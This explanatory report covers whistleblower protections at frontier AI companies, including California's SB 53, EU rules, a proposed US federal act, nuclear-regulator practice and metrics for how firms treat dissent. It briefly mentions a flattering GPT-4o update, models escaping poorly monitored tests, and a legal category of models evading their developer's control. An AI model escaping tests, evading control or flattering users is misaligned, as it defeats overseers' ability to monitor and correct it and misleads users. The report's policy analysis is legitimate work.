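Other developers are harder to compare. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, because prospective employees would also benefit from reading it.

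### Dangers that are legal

A company can break its own promise not to retaliate, so employees also need a law they can enforce. The most specific such law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the whistleblower section of SB 53. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The danger need not involve any breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report but does not have to be right.

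The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Most of the concerns that OpenAI's staff are known to have raised would probably not have qualified.

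| Concern | Would it count as a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update flattered people | No. Harm to users' mental health is not on the list. |
| A ChatGPT user might attack someone | No. A person would commit the crime, not the model. |
| OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly | Possibly. Escapes and hacking are on the list, but the employee would need reason to expect harm above the threshold. |
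| A model might help a beginner to make a nerve agent | Probably, if the help was expert-level and not already publicly available. |

SB 53 also does not specify how likely the harm must be, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". An engineer and a manager who disagree about the chance of a disaster could therefore also disagree about whether the law applies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this uncertainty may keep people quiet.

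Employees can avoid the threshold by reporting a breach of the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a breach is illegal, and California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report an illegal act. If the framework required a test that was skipped, the tester could report this without estimating how many people it might kill. Unfortunately, this also gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks.

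A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear who meets this definition, and LawAI thinks it could include a large share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team. Contractors are not covered, although developers often use them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill.

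Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for covered employees, tell the reporter every month what they have done about the concern, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. These duties fill part of the gap in OpenAI's policy, but only for the dangers and breaches that SB 53 covers. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but weak suspicion may therefore have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

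If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. The rule would probably not have helped the executive under SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision, because the risks it lists do not include the safety of children using a chatbot.

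The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. That is 0.002 percent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large. A lawsuit for damages is a bigger deterrent, but only if the employee can afford to sue and is willing to spend years on it. A judge can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

European law also ties protection to lawbreaking but leaves a smaller gap. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and requires employers with at least 50 staff to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that only from 2 August 2026 does this protection cover reports about the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose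 models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report to the AI Office, which supervises these developers. They can stay anonymous, write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its permitted users. The tool opened in November 2025, about eight months before the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection applied to such reports. A researcher in San Francisco could probably use the tool too, but would struggle to enforce European protection against a dismissal in California.

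EU law can protect someone who goes to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, this protection may apply if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is close to what the 2024 letter requested for people whose warnings have failed.

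The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal had not become law by early December 2026, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

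The amendment would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law already uses this standard for government employees, so judges have experience with it. The amendment would also cover contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that the original bill could still leave out some outside evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53.

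### What the US nuclear regulator expects

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had broader expectations for nuclear plants since 1996, when it told operators in a policy statement to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". Under the policy, managers should encourage staff to raise concerns, review them promptly, prioritize those that matter most for safety, and tell the people who raised them the outcome. The policy is guidance, but a separate regulation bans retaliation. Workers can also take concerns straight to the Commission, which stations inspectors at the plants.

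The Commission used its powers most forcefully at Millstone in Connecticut, where workers had complained of retaliation for years. In October 1996, with all three reactors shut down, it ordered the owner to draw up a plan for handling employees' concerns and hire an independent team to monitor it. Before restarting a reactor, the owner had to satisfy the Commission that workers could speak up, so being unreceptive could prolong a very expensive shutdown. Two of the reactors eventually restarted, and the Commission lifted the order in 1999.

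Expectations without that kind of pressure have been less reliable. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had been subject to the policy statement for six years. In 2016 the Commission warned the owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee that some of the plant's operators did not feel free to raise concerns. The Commission acted without waiting for an accident, as an early warning should allow, but the problem had still developed under its oversight. Because the policy applied to every plant at once, researchers have no comparison group for estimating how much safer it made them.

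The Commission also has a procedure for its own staff, called the differing professional opinion. An employee who disagrees with an official position submits a written objection. A panel examines it, and the employee can propose one of the members. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision, which the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant was not meeting the terms of its licence, given new evidence about nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the Commission's top manager rejected Peck's appeal. The documents became public, so outside experts could judge both arguments.

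A procedure like this would give the tester at an AI developer two things that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises: a say in who reviews the concern and a written explanation of the decision. It doesn't remove fear, however. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2017 that the Commission failed to give its own staff the environment it demanded of plants. If three reviewers each spent 40 hours on a case at $250 an hour, the review would cost $30,000. A company could not afford that for every complaint about a chatbot's tone, but the cost would be small for a dispute over a $2 million delay.

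### What outsiders could measure

Six measures could help outsiders to judge how a company treats dissent.

| Measure | What it captures | How a company could game it | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the written policy | What the company promises | Write a good policy and ignore it | OpenAI, and Anthropic in part |
| Anonymous staff survey run by a third party | Fear, and concerns that staff kept back | Pressure staff, or choose easy questions | No developer known |
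| Time to resolve concerns | Whether answers come soon enough to be useful | Close cases early, or leave out open ones | No developer known |
| Share of reports made anonymously | How far people who report trust the company | Discourage anonymous reports | No developer known |
| Substantiated retaliation | Retaliation that somebody managed to prove | Set the standard of proof very high | No developer known |
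| Reasons for overruling objections | Whether anyone examined the concern | Publish only the easy cases | No developer known |

**Policy quality** is the easiest to compare. The AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade developers for the Future of Life Institute, covers whistleblowing among many subjects, so a company's overall grade is a poor measure of how it treats dissent. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November, OpenAI linked to its policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had unpublished ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. A month later, Anthropic published its policy on breaches of its scaling policy. The public comparison may have encouraged this, though AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July.

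In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the revision, so it was partly judging its own advice. Over the next ten months, OpenAI's models escaped from tests that two employees had said were poorly monitored, and the company dismissed three safety researchers in disputed circumstances. An observer who judged developers by their policies would have expected OpenAI to be the most receptive, though one company is not enough to show that good policies are useless.

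**An anonymous survey** is the only one of the six measures that can detect silence directly, by asking whether people had a safety concern in the past year that they didn't raise. The employer should not see individual answers, and the third party should not report results for teams so small that a manager could guess who wrote what. Frightened people may still not reply. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees withheld a concern, and 40 percent of them answer the survey, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. The survey will show that 18 percent withheld a concern (120 of 680), when the true figure is 30 percent. Publishing the response rate for each department would help readers spot this problem. Regulators could build on surveys of nuclear plants, whose scores correlated with several measures of safety performance.

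**Time to resolve concerns** matters because an answer after the launch is almost useless to the tester. The average can mislead if it leaves out open cases. A company that closes 36 simple cases in five days each and leaves four difficult ones open for 200 days can truthfully report that it resolves concerns in five days on average. With the open cases included, the average is already 24.5 days. A better measure would be the share of launch-related concerns that got a reasoned answer before the launch.

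**The share of anonymous reports** is hard to interpret without the total. Suppose staff file 60 named and 40 anonymous reports. If the company then scares off half of the anonymous reporters, the anonymous share drops from 40 to 25 percent (20 of 80), and the company looks more trusted. A falling share is a good sign only if the number of named reports rises. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, cites a study in which staff moved from a web form to speaking face to face as they came to trust their organisation.

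The number of **substantiated retaliation** cases will usually be close to zero, whether a company is fair or just good at finding other reasons for dismissals. An auditor could instead compare what happens to people who raised concerns and to similar colleagues, but small numbers make this difficult too. If 50 people raise concerns and eight leave within a year, when normal turnover would be five, that doesn't prove retaliation, because chance alone would produce eight or more departures about one time in eight. The auditor also can't follow people who reported anonymously.

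**The reasons for overruling objections** come closest to measuring receptiveness, because they show whether managers understood the concern. The company should record them before the outcome of the launch is known, since it is easy to write a persuasive explanation for a decision that went well. Many of these records would contain secrets, so an auditor may have to read a random sample on the public's behalf.

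AIWI said in December 2025 that no AI company had yet published reports on the use and outcomes of its whistleblowing system. Anthropic had informally given some figures on use to the evaluator METR. According to PolicyRisk, from January 2027 California's attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. The summary may provide some figures, but it will combine the reports, so it may not reveal which company each one concerns.

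*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy, though not of whether its decisions were right. If auditors could also interview staff and read the files on closed cases, they could check all six measures at modest expense. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one who doesn't ask for the files on complaints like the tester's.
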